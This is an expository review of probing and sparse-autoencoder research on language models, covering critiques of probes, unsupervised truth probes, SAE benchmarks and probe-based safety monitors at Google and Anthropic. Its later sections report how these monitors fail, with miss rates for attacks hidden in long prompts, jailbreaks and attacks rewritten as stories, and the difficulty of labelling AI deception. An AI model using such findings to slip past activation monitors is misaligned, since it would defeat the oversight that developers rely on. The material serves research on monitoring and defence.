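A probe can also correctly identify what the activations contain and still mislead people about how the network works. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the task, both sentences in every pair were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the judgement. They then probed the networks for tense using ordinary sentences. For one network, the probe's accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 82.9% after training on the same amount of mixed-tense data and 50% for guessing.

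Much of the information came from the word representations the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started a similar network from random word representations, their probes' accuracy on tense fell from 82% to 61%. The probes had a hidden layer, but no word that carries tense appeared in both the training and test sets, so memorising those words can't explain the result.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested more directly whether a model uses the information that probes find, by deleting that information and measuring the effect on the model's predictions. To delete it, they trained a linear probe, removed the direction it relied on from the activations, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always giving the most common answer.

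In the two-activation example, the probe relies on the direction (2, −1). Removing it from activations *a* means subtracting

((*a* · *w*)/(*w* · *w*)) × *w*,

where *w* is (2, −1). For (1.0, 0.5), the fraction is 1.5/5 = 0.3, which leaves (0.4, 0.8). The other request, (0.2, 0.6), becomes (0.28, 0.56). Both now score −0.5, so the probe can no longer tell them apart.

Elazar and colleagues applied this to BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text around them. Probes on its last layer identified the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the most common answer. Removing this information barely changed BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing information about 12 broad parts of speech lowered it from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%.

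The comparison with random directions makes the result for parts of speech convincing, but the result for phrases is less clear. In that test, BERT's input included the words it was predicting, which made the task easy. When the researchers hid those words, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%. The researchers suggested that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer use them in the last.

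"Amnesic Probing" found almost no correlation (0.085) between a probe's accuracy and the importance of the property it detected. This is weak evidence, because the paper tested only six properties and had to remove anywhere from 22 to 738 directions to erase each one. But a single property that a probe detects well and BERT barely needs is enough to show that a model doesn't necessarily use the information a probe finds in it.

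Sometimes the network does use what a probe finds. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) trained probes to detect whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural. They then used the probes to correct a language model's activations while it read difficult sentences, and the model became much better at matching verbs to their subjects. In both cases, the researchers had to intervene in the network to learn whether it used the information, because probing alone could not have shown this.

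### Opinion around 2021

Belinkov (2021) reviewed the dispute in *Probing Classifiers*. He had used probes for years and had also co-written one of the critical papers. He called probing a prominent way to analyse language models, but asked what a score of 87.8 would mean without something to compare it with. Researchers had compared their probes with untrained networks, human performance and dedicated models, and the same score can look good or bad depending on the comparison.

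Belinkov concluded that probes could support relative claims, such as that one network makes a property easier to extract than another. Absolute claims about the quality of a network's representations seemed difficult to make, and claims that a network uses a property required interventions. He found few cases in which probing had helped improve a model. He recommended suitable controls for future studies and did not suggest that researchers stop probing.

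The last limitation on his list was that researchers must choose a property before they can probe for it. They also need labelled examples, so in practice most probing had been limited to English text and a limited set of properties. Someone worried about an AI system's hidden behaviour may not know what to look for, and no choice of controls solves that problem.

### Truth probes without labels

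One attempt to do without labels tried to find out what a language model knows. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, or CCS. It takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and records the activations once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". A probe assigns each version a probability of being true, *p*⁺ and *p*⁻. Training then minimises

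[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [the smaller of *p*⁺ and *p*⁻]².

The first part pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1. The second keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. The training uses no labels showing which answers are correct.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that many properties other than truth satisfy these conditions equally well. Suppose a probe sets *p*⁺ to 1 and *p*⁻ to 0 whenever the question has an even number of words, and does the reverse otherwise. The probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero, the lowest possible. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, so the paper also includes experiments.

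Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts asking whether a film review was positive. CCS and two other methods that don't use labels had classified the reviews well without the added words, but with them, accuracy fell to chance level, 50%. The other two methods sorted the prompts by the added word instead, and so did many of the CCS probes. In a more realistic test, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion rather than the review's. The researchers admitted that the probes might simply have detected whether Alice's word matched the answer being tested.

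The paper strongly refutes the claim that CCS picks out knowledge because of its consistency, but it does not refute probes trained with labels. Farquhar and colleagues used logistic regression with labels as an upper limit for comparison, and it worked well in all their experiments. They were concerned that people may be unable to provide correct labels for systems whose knowledge exceeds their own. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) later tried to repair the approach by normalising the activations differently before probing.

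Labelled probes can also pick up the wrong property. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested a probe for malicious requests that scored 98.8% on data like its training set but 7.5% on HarmBench, a different collection of harmful requests. The probe got 90.6% of ordinary instructions right, so it apparently classified almost anything unfamiliar as harmless. The paper suggests that such probes may learn superficial word patterns. This is the most serious doubt for anyone who wants to use a probe as an alarm, but the evidence appeared after much of the field had turned to sparse autoencoders.

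### How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse autoencoders are a different approach to the problem of labels. They are designed to split the activations into all the separate items the network represents, rather than to search for one property.

Single neurons do not usually correspond to single concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This can work if only a few concepts are active at a time.

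Bricken and colleagues first tried to train models whose neurons each stood for one thing. They found that training can favour ambiguous neurons even without superposition. For example, suppose a model has a single neuron, which can only be on or off, to represent four equally common, mutually exclusive concepts, each followed by a different word. If the neuron switches on for one concept, three next words remain possible whenever it is off, and the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it switches on for two, two words remain possible whether it is on or off, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7, so the ambiguous neuron predicts better. The researchers therefore left the language model as it was and trained a second network to interpret its activations.

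That second network, the autoencoder, has an encoder and a decoder. In Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the standard version is

*z* = ReLU(W_enc(*x* − *b*_pre) + *b*_enc),

*x̂* = W_dec *z* + *b*_pre.

Here *x* is the list of activations. The encoder turns it into a much longer list *z*, whose items are the latents, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder gives each latent a direction in the space of activations and adds these directions together, in proportion to the latents' values, to produce the reconstruction *x̂*. The two *b* terms in the encoder are biases. Training minimises

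‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁.

The first part is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the latents and multiplies the sum by λ, which encourages the autoencoder to use only a few of them.

Suppose the activations are (1.2, 1.6), the biases are zero, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could reproduce the activations exactly with 1.2 of the first direction and 1.6 of the second, or with 2 of the third. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.28 for the first solution and 0.20 for the second, so training pushes the autoencoder toward the single latent. Shrinking that latent from 2 to 1.95 lowers the loss further, because the penalty falls by 0.005 while the reconstruction error rises by only 0.0025. Gao and colleagues avoided this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* largest latents for each input.

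Each latent resembles a linear probe, since the encoder multiplies the activations by weights and adds a bias. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, treat a sparse autoencoder as a set of linear probes without known labels. Researchers train the set first and then find out what each latent responds to, usually by reading the texts that activate it most. They can therefore find concepts that nobody thought to look for.

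Researchers need labels again when they check what a latent means. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier automated test gave a high score to an explanation that covered every "stop", which was much too broad. The training loss also doesn't guarantee that a concept someone cares about, such as dishonesty, will have its own latent.

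### The results that raised hopes

Bricken and colleagues decomposed the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model into 4,096 latents and argued that the typical latent was interpretable. They wrote that a successful decomposition would let people monitor a model for a particular concept, change its behaviour predictably, or demonstrate that it was using a property on a specific example. Such a demonstration would answer the main complaint about probes, and they compared it to the evidence that influence functions provide.

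Another paper from that autumn, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), reports that latents were easier to interpret than the units found by comparable methods. It also mentions an ambitious hope, called enumerative safety, that a complete list of a model's concepts might let people guarantee that it would not do something dangerous, such as deceive them. A probe could not provide that guarantee, because it tests only for a property chosen in advance.

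The obvious doubt was whether sparse autoencoders would work on a model people actually used. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied them to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, using autoencoders with up to 34 million latents. Many latents responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the autoencoders were trained only on text. According to the paper, the latents could also steer the model. In a blog post with the same title, the programmer Simon Willison called the work "big advances" and highlighted latents for sycophantic and sarcastic praise.

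About two weeks later, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported an autoencoder with 16 million latents for GPT-4. In large autoencoders, many latents stop activating on any input. This happened to up to 90% of latents in some of their trials, but they reduced the share to 7% in their largest autoencoder.

The same papers contained reasons for caution. Bricken and colleagues looked for a simple measure of whether an autoencoder was working and found nothing satisfactory. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the reconstructions from their largest autoencoder. By a common measure, this preserved 98.2% of the model's performance. But the baseline for that measure is a model with those activations set to zero, which performs so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well. By the measure Gao and colleagues preferred, the autoencoder lost so much of what GPT-4 needed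 that GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train it.

### How far the field had dismissed probes

Critics were right to doubt probes as explanations, and they came close to dismissing them for that purpose. The work on BERT and on tense established convincingly that a probe's accuracy alone does not show that a network uses a property. But the critics kept using probes. Elazar and colleagues described their method as an extension of probing, and it begins by training a probe.

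The case against probes as detectors was much weaker. Nearly all the experiments of 2019 and 2020 began with probes that could predict something. If a probe reliably recognises harmful requests, a company can use it to flag them whether or not the model relies on the same information. The probe does need to keep working on new kinds of request, which the early critics mostly did not test. Neither Belinkov's review nor the critical papers he discussed concluded that probes were useless for detection, which would have been premature.

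Sparse autoencoders largely superseded probes, although nobody had refuted probes. The prospect of finding concepts nobody had specified was a good reason to try sparse autoencoders, but it was not evidence that they detect known concepts better. Gao and colleagues tested their latents on 61 labelled datasets. They picked the best single latent for each dataset, and it did better than the best single activation from the original model. This was an easier baseline than an ordinary linear probe, which combines all of a layer's activations.

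## The return of linear probes

By early 2025, researchers had worked extensively on sparse autoencoders, but few had compared them with simpler methods on a practical task. Two groups then tested them on detecting labelled properties, which linear probes already did. Both groups thought the autoencoders had a good chance of outperforming probes under difficult conditions, but ordinary probes did better in both comparisons.

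### A comparison on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball or whether a headline had appeared on the front page. They ran the texts through Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters, and recorded one layer's activations at the last token.

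To build a sparse-autoencoder probe, they passed these activations through an autoencoder, picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a logistic regression on those latents alone. They compared this probe with a logistic regression on the activations themselves and four other standard classifiers, including a small neural network.

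An autoencoder calculates its latents from the activations, so they can't contain information that the activations lack, and any advantage had to come from making the probe easier to learn. A linear probe on this layer has 3,584 weights. With 20 labelled examples, many settings of those weights fit the labels perfectly, and many of those settings fail on new texts. A probe that can use only 16 latents, each with a recognisable meaning, has fewer ways to fit the labels but fail on new texts. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore expected autoencoders to help most when labels were few, unbalanced or unreliable.

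They measured how much a practitioner would gain by adding sparse-autoencoder probes to the other methods. For each dataset they chose the method with the best AUROC on validation data, which they kept apart from the test data, and then measured the chosen method on the test data. They did this once with the sparse-autoencoder probes among the candidates and once without. (Choosing by test score would have favoured the autoencoders, since an extra candidate can never lower the best test score.)

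| Condition | What they varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 balanced training examples | Autoencoder probe chosen for 14 of 113 datasets; average score slightly lower with it available |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% "yes" examples | No average gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of labels flipped | No average gain over logistic regression at any level |
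| Distribution shift | 8 datasets with altered test texts | Logistic regression usually better |

In the last two conditions, the validation data would have been a poor guide to the test data, so the researchers compared a single sparse-autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression. The core results were similar on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with a different family of autoencoders.

The distribution-shift tests show that a latent with a clear meaning can still fail. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, and a single latent did so with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUROC dropped to 0.64 because the latent did not respond to the French phrase at all. Irrelevant latents were a smaller problem. For three of the tasks, the researchers had a language model rank eight latents by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant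 one raised the AUROC on the altered texts by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another, far less than the shift had lowered it.

In an earlier test, a team at Anthropic led by Trenton Bricken reported in 2024 that autoencoder probes had a slight advantage in detecting biology-related misuse. The team used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text rather than its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 datasets, the share on which the autoencoder probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

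They then gave the baseline a way to use the whole text too, with an attention probe. It computes two linear scores for each token, one for how relevant the token is and one for how strongly it suggests a "yes". If *rₜ* is the relevance of token *t* and *sₜ* its other score, the output is

(e^(*r*₁)*s*₁ + … + e^(*rₙ*)*sₙ*) / (e^(*r*₁) + … + e^(*rₙ*)).

Suppose an attention probe is applied to a text with two tokens, whose relevance scores are 2 and 0 and whose other scores are 4 and −1. A softmax turns the relevance scores into weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the probe's output is 3.4, whereas a plain average would give 1.5. When attention probes were added to the comparison, the autoencoders' share of wins fell to 8.7%.

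Kantamneni and Engels wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that promising results for autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once they looked hard for a strong baseline. They found this discouraging because they had wanted the autoencoders to outperform the baselines, so they are unlikely to have biased the tests against autoencoders. They also tried eight autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, and the newer ones were not significantly better.

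A reader of their post objected that even a perfect sparse autoencoder might do worse in this comparison. The same layer was used for all the datasets, and it might not represent every concept well. Some concepts may also have more parts than a few latents can cover. This is a good reason not to use the results to judge whether autoencoders find the model's real concepts, but it matters much less to somebody who has labelled data and needs a detector.

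### Harmful requests at Google DeepMind

Smith and colleagues tested the chat version of Gemma 2 9B on a single task, recognising requests with harmful intent. The two comparisons are not fully independent, because they share two researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, and rely mainly on the same family of autoencoders.

The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. To make the task harder, the team added jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to comply) to harmful requests and put harmful-looking text inside harmless tasks, such as counting its words. There were 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples. Another 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from other datasets and used different jailbreaks and different harmless tasks, such as listing synonyms. A probe that had only learned to recognise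 the training jailbreaks would therefore do badly on these examples.

The team expected autoencoders to generalise better than linear probes, though not to beat them on familiar data. Harmful intent might be a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, each with its own latent or small group of latents. A probe limited to those latents would have little capacity to learn accidental differences between the datasets, while a linear probe could use thousands of activations to do so.

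The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution data. The best single latent could not fit the training set. A probe with about 20 latents fit the training set and worked on new examples of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe out of distribution.

The original autoencoders had been trained on general text and none of the chatbot's replies, so the team fine-tuned them on chat data to make the comparison fairer. This closed only about half the gap. The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoders' reconstructions of the activations. The probes' scores were almost unchanged on familiar test data but fell by 0.048 out of distribution, or by 0.039 with the fine-tuned autoencoders. The autoencoders had therefore discarded some of the information the linear probes needed for unfamiliar requests.

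Smith and colleagues could not say whether this was the main cause. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent. If so, a linear probe would succeed by combining many smaller clues, and an autoencoder could work as designed but still be a poor basis for this detector.

### The help autoencoders gave with the data

Sparse autoencoders did help the DeepMind team clean their data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. The team found that only the harmless dataset contained questions, and they removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. The linear probe beat the sparse autoencoders with a near-perfect score, but without this cleaning it would presumably have learned the same shortcuts and generalised less well.

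Kantamneni and colleagues had a similar result with a latent that responded to ungrammatical text and often disagreed with the labels in CoLA, a standard grammar dataset. They asked three language models to judge 1,000 of its sentences, and the models' majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. Once the researchers knew to look for labelling errors, they found many of the same ones with an ordinary probe. On the mislabelled sentences, however, the latent was considerably more accurate than the probe, which had been trained on the faulty labels.

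In the comments on the DeepMind post, Sam Marks, who co-wrote *Sparse Feature Circuits*, argued that probing experiments of this kind miss what makes autoencoders useful. In those experiments, an algorithm picked the latents, and nobody read them to decide which ones a detector of harmful intent should use. In his earlier work, researchers had inspected the latents behind a classifier of biographies and removed those related to gender. This made the classifier depend less on gender, even though they had no data that separated gender from occupation.

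Marks is right that neither comparison tested this use. But human judgement would not have prevented the "living room" latent from failing in French, because anyone would have approved it for that task. Marks also conceded that deleting certain words from the biographies works well, which made his own example less impressive.

Smith and colleagues wrote that the probing results alone would not have changed their plans. They also considered other groups' negative results on steering and on making models forget information, and the small number of tasks on which autoencoders had beaten a good baseline. They moved on to comparing versions of a model, studying models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive, and interpreting models that reason in writing. They kept autoencoders as a tool for investigating unexplained behaviour. The linear probes had worked better than they expected, and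 they suggested that developers could already use probes to monitor for unsafe behaviour with little compute.

### Flagging high-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag conversations in which a model's answer could lead to serious harm, such as those asking for medical or investment advice. They trained the probes on one layer of Llama 3.3 70B, using example texts written by GPT-4o, and tested them on six very different datasets, including medical notes and prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

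The probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91, about as good as monitors made from separate language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The researchers chose an attention probe, but averaging a plain linear score over all the tokens worked almost as well.

The main advantage of a probe is that it needs far less computation than a separate monitor. A monitor has to read the whole conversation, which takes roughly one multiplication per parameter for every token, or 8 billion for a model with 8 billion parameters. Llama has already computed its activations to reply, and the layer has 8,192 of them per token. An attention probe multiplies each by two weights, which makes about 16,000 multiplications per token, or 500,000 times fewer. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about a million times less computation. Only someone with access to the model's activations can get this reduction,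 which usually means the company that runs the model.

A mean AUROC of 0.91 still leaves many errors. At a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. If 1,000 out of a million conversations were high-stakes, the probe would catch 430 of them and raise 9,990 false alarms. A company could not block users on that basis, but it could send the flagged conversations to a more expensive monitor.

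McKenzie and colleagues tried a version of this, using a language model to also evaluate the conversations on which the probe was least certain. The combination usually did better than the language model alone with the same amount of computation, and it could often match the language model with a half or a third of the computation. It came close to the strongest monitor, a prompted copy of Llama 3.3 70B, but did not surpass it, and it used much less computation.

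Individual words could mislead the probe. It flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency". It could also miss a request for "responsible money laundering". GPT-4o had labelled both the training and the test data, so the probe may partly have learned GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes, although the researchers found that people mostly agreed with the labels.

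### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

A monitor for a public product must handle a much wider range of inputs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's attempt to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which is hard because students and security staff ask similar questions for good reasons. Gemini also accepts prompts of about a million tokens. Training on prompts that long cost 22 times as much, so the team wanted a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

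The ordinary linear probe, which averages its score over all the tokens, missed 99.13% of attacks hidden in long prompts, because averaging dilutes the high scores of a short harmful request. Suppose the 100 tokens of a harmful request each score 5 and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is 2, and the probe raises an alarm. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 of a harmless prompt.

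Taking the highest score instead causes the opposite problem, too many false alarms on long inputs. Even if each harmless token had only a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, an input of 900,000 independent tokens would produce at least one false alarm 59% of the time.

The team's remedy was to look at short stretches of text. Their selected probe passes each token's activations through a small neural network, calculates an attention-weighted average for every window of ten tokens, and reports the highest average. A harmful passage then can't disappear in a long text, and a single odd token is less likely to set off an alarm. These are the results for some of the detectors:

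| Detector | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 99.13% | 70.48% | 47.56% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.73% | 2.95% | 14.15% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 2.40% | 43.39% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Selected probe | 3.03% | 2.41% | 42.46% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
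| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor | 6.06% | 8.74% | 20.65% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and blocking normal users is harmful. By this measure, the selected probe came close to Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues write that a variant of this probe outperformed all the language models, but their results give it an error of 2.50%, which is worse than Flash. Letting the probe decide the clear cases and sending the other 8% to Flash gave a lower error than either alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. The findings informed the probes Google now uses in its public versions of Gemini.

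The selected probe still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as part of a story, twice the share that Flash missed. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

The linear probe's 70% miss rate on jailbreaks is surprising after the AUROC of 0.999 a year earlier. The subject was harder, but the two figures also measure different things. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a new jailbreak lowered every score by the same amount, the AUROC would not change, but a monitor with a fixed threshold would start missing attacks. A high AUROC on unfamiliar data is therefore not enough to show that a probe is ready for use.

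Anthropic also tested probes in its defences. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4 that screens conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Combining the probe with a classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 made the system harder to defeat than the small classifier alone and reduced computation by a factor of 100. The researchers set every system to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations.

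Errors were also more independent between the probe and the separate classifier than between two separate classifiers. If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks, only 1% get past both when their errors are independent, but 10% do when they always miss the same attacks.

### New combinations of concepts

A probe can also fail when concepts from its training data appear in new combinations. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., March 2026) attributes this failure to superposition.

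Suppose a layer with two activations represents three concepts, A, B and C, by the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.8, −0.6). A probe for A sees only two kinds of training example. Texts with A and B have activations (1, 1), and texts with B and C have (−0.8, 0.4). The linear rule that separates them by the widest margin is

score = 3*a*₁ + *a*₂ − 1,

which gives 3 for the texts with A and −3 for the texts without it. A new text combines A and C, so its activations are (0.2, −0.6). Its score is −1, and the probe wrongly reports that A is absent. A different linear rule would get all three kinds right, but nothing in the training data favours it. In other cases no linear rule works.

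The theory suggests that the difference between linear and nonlinear methods could matter in real models. If a network represents a million concepts and 100 are active at a time, a suitable nonlinear method needs about 920 activations to recover them, while a linear one needs about 20,000. A typical layer has around 4,000, which is enough for the nonlinear method but not for the linear one.

In experiments on artificial data with up to 500 concepts, linear probes were right 83% of the time on new combinations. A method that learned a dictionary and then solved a separate optimisation problem for each input was right 92% of the time. With many more concepts, this second method failed to learn a good dictionary and fell behind the probes. Sparse autoencoders were not consistently better than probes at any size.

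Barin-Pacela and colleagues could not test new combinations of concepts in real language models, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations from the training data. On ordinary test data from Gemma 2 2B, linear probes averaged 95.6%, their own method 95.8% and sparse autoencoders 94.6%. They showed that linear probes can fail on new combinations, but not how often this happens with probes on real models.

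### Detecting errors and predicting them

Developers would also like probes to warn them when a model is about to make something up. In *Detection Without Correction* (April 2026), Roy, Misra and colleagues compared probes with a simple baseline, the probability the model had assigned to the words of its own answer. They asked 500 trivia questions of seven models, with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, and tried to tell right answers from wrong ones using each method.

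The baseline outperformed the probe in five of the seven models, including all those with at least 410 million parameters. The probe did better only in the two smallest models, where neither method worked well. For Pythia-6.9B, the baseline's AUROC was 0.761 and the probe's was 0.660. The paper's abstract gives a larger gap of 0.157, which does not match these results.

One advantage of a probe is that it can read the activations before the model generates any text. But the AUROC at that point was only 0.663 for Pythia-1.4B and 0.630 for Qwen2.5-7B, too low for a dependable warning. The study also tested only models far smaller than the leading ones, so the comparison could come out differently for larger models.

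Probes can also detect an error without predicting its effect. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) put errors into chains of arithmetic. Their probes recognised the corrupted context almost perfectly, but detecting the corruption did not predict whether the model's final answer would be right.

Timing can also be a problem. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) examines probes meant to warn before a model gets stuck repeating itself. The probes gave early warning of most loops in the Apertus and Llama models, but not in Mistral. The detection rate for Mistral was 0.99, and the alarms were correct, but they came too late to prevent the loops.

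### Which of the older doubts still matter

The strongest criticism of probes around 2020 was that a network may not use the information a probe finds in it. Nobody has answered this criticism, and newer results support it. Roy and colleagues, for instance, never turned a wrong answer into a right one by pushing the activations along the direction their probe had found. But a company that only wants to filter requests can use a probe without knowing whether the network uses the same information. Marks made the same distinction when he argued that a probe used only as a classifier is an ordinary baseline, not a way of interpreting a model.

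Probes therefore came back mostly for a purpose that the older criticism had hardly addressed. They remain about as doubtful as before as evidence of how a network works, and researchers were still publishing on that question in October 2026, in papers such as *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026).

The worry that a flexible probe might learn the task by itself also matters much less when the probe is used as a monitor, because a monitor is supposed to learn its task. Google's engineers could therefore add a small neural network without defeating the monitor's purpose. The probe they selected is no longer strictly linear, though Anthropic's still is.

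Successful detection does not establish that a probe has learned the right property. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed that probes meant to identify true statements failed on simple changes such as negation, so the probes may have learned something that only correlates with truth. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites this result as a reason to prioritize performance on out-of-distribution data over performance on familiar data.

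Better training may help probes generalise. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) restricted probes to a few directions associated with a model's different personas. These probes generalised better across ten datasets than probes on the raw activations. The Gemini team also found that broad generalisation required both a suitable design and varied training data.

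Such tests depend on reliable labels, which are hardest to get for deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the proposed workarounds are not enough on their own. A false statement may be a mistake, and a model that lies because a prompt told it to play a liar is following instructions. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, found that linear probes detected such behaviour better than sparse autoencoders did. This supports using probes over autoencoders, but it can't show that either would detect a model that was deceiving people for reasons of its own.

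## Whether sparse autoencoders were written off too early

Sparse autoencoders lost to linear probes at detection. In January 2025 they also did badly at steering. Steering had produced the method's best-known demonstration. In 2024 Anthropic turned up a single latent in Claude and got a chatbot that worked the Golden Gate Bridge into its replies. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested whether latents could do this for hundreds of concepts and whether simpler methods did it better. (This is the benchmark that Potts helped to build.)

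### The AxBench test

Wu and colleagues used Google's published sparse autoencoders for two sizes of Gemma 2, at two layers of each model. For each layer, they drew 500 latents from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents with short descriptions written by language models. Each description served as a concept that Gemma had to work into its answer to an ordinary instruction.

To steer with a latent, they took the direction *d* that the decoder assigns to it and added it to the model's activations with a strength α:

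new activations = old activations + α*d*.

A language model acting as judge gave each response a rating of 0, 1 or 2 on three counts: whether it contained the concept, whether it was relevant to the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the ratings,

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

and it counts as 0 if any rating is 0.

Two responses from later tests by Jørgensen and Hansen show how the scoring works. A model steered towards alcohol, when asked how to say "good evening" in French, answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about drinking too much. The judge gave the response 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so its score was the harmonic mean, 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. A model steered towards China, when asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, recommended the sights of Beijing. That response got 2 for the concept,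 0 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so it scored 0, although the ordinary mean of its ratings is 1.

The harmonic mean suits the task because steering involves a trade-off. A low steering strength α leaves the concept out, but Wu and colleagues found that raising α always made the answers less relevant. They therefore tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the best one using five instructions and measured the result on five others.

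They compared the latents with methods that learn from labelled examples, using 144 examples per concept, which cost less than a cent to generate. The simplest is the difference in means. It takes the average activations on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as *d*. ReFT-r1, a method of their own, learns one direction that is meant to both detect and steer. LoRA is a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional parameters. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction telling Gemma to include the concept. These are some of the average scores:

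| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, latents chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

A score of 0.165 is very low, less than a fifth of what prompting scored. If one response in nine scored 1.5 and the rest scored 0, the average would be about the same.

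The claim in the paper's subtitle that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders" does not hold for every baseline. Steering along a linear probe's direction worked even less well than steering with a latent, although the probe was among the best detectors. The difference in means beat the latents in only about 60% of direct comparisons.

For the row of latents chosen with labels, Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to find the latent that best detected each concept. Detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering got slightly worse. Evidently, a latent that detects a concept doesn't always make the model produce text about it.

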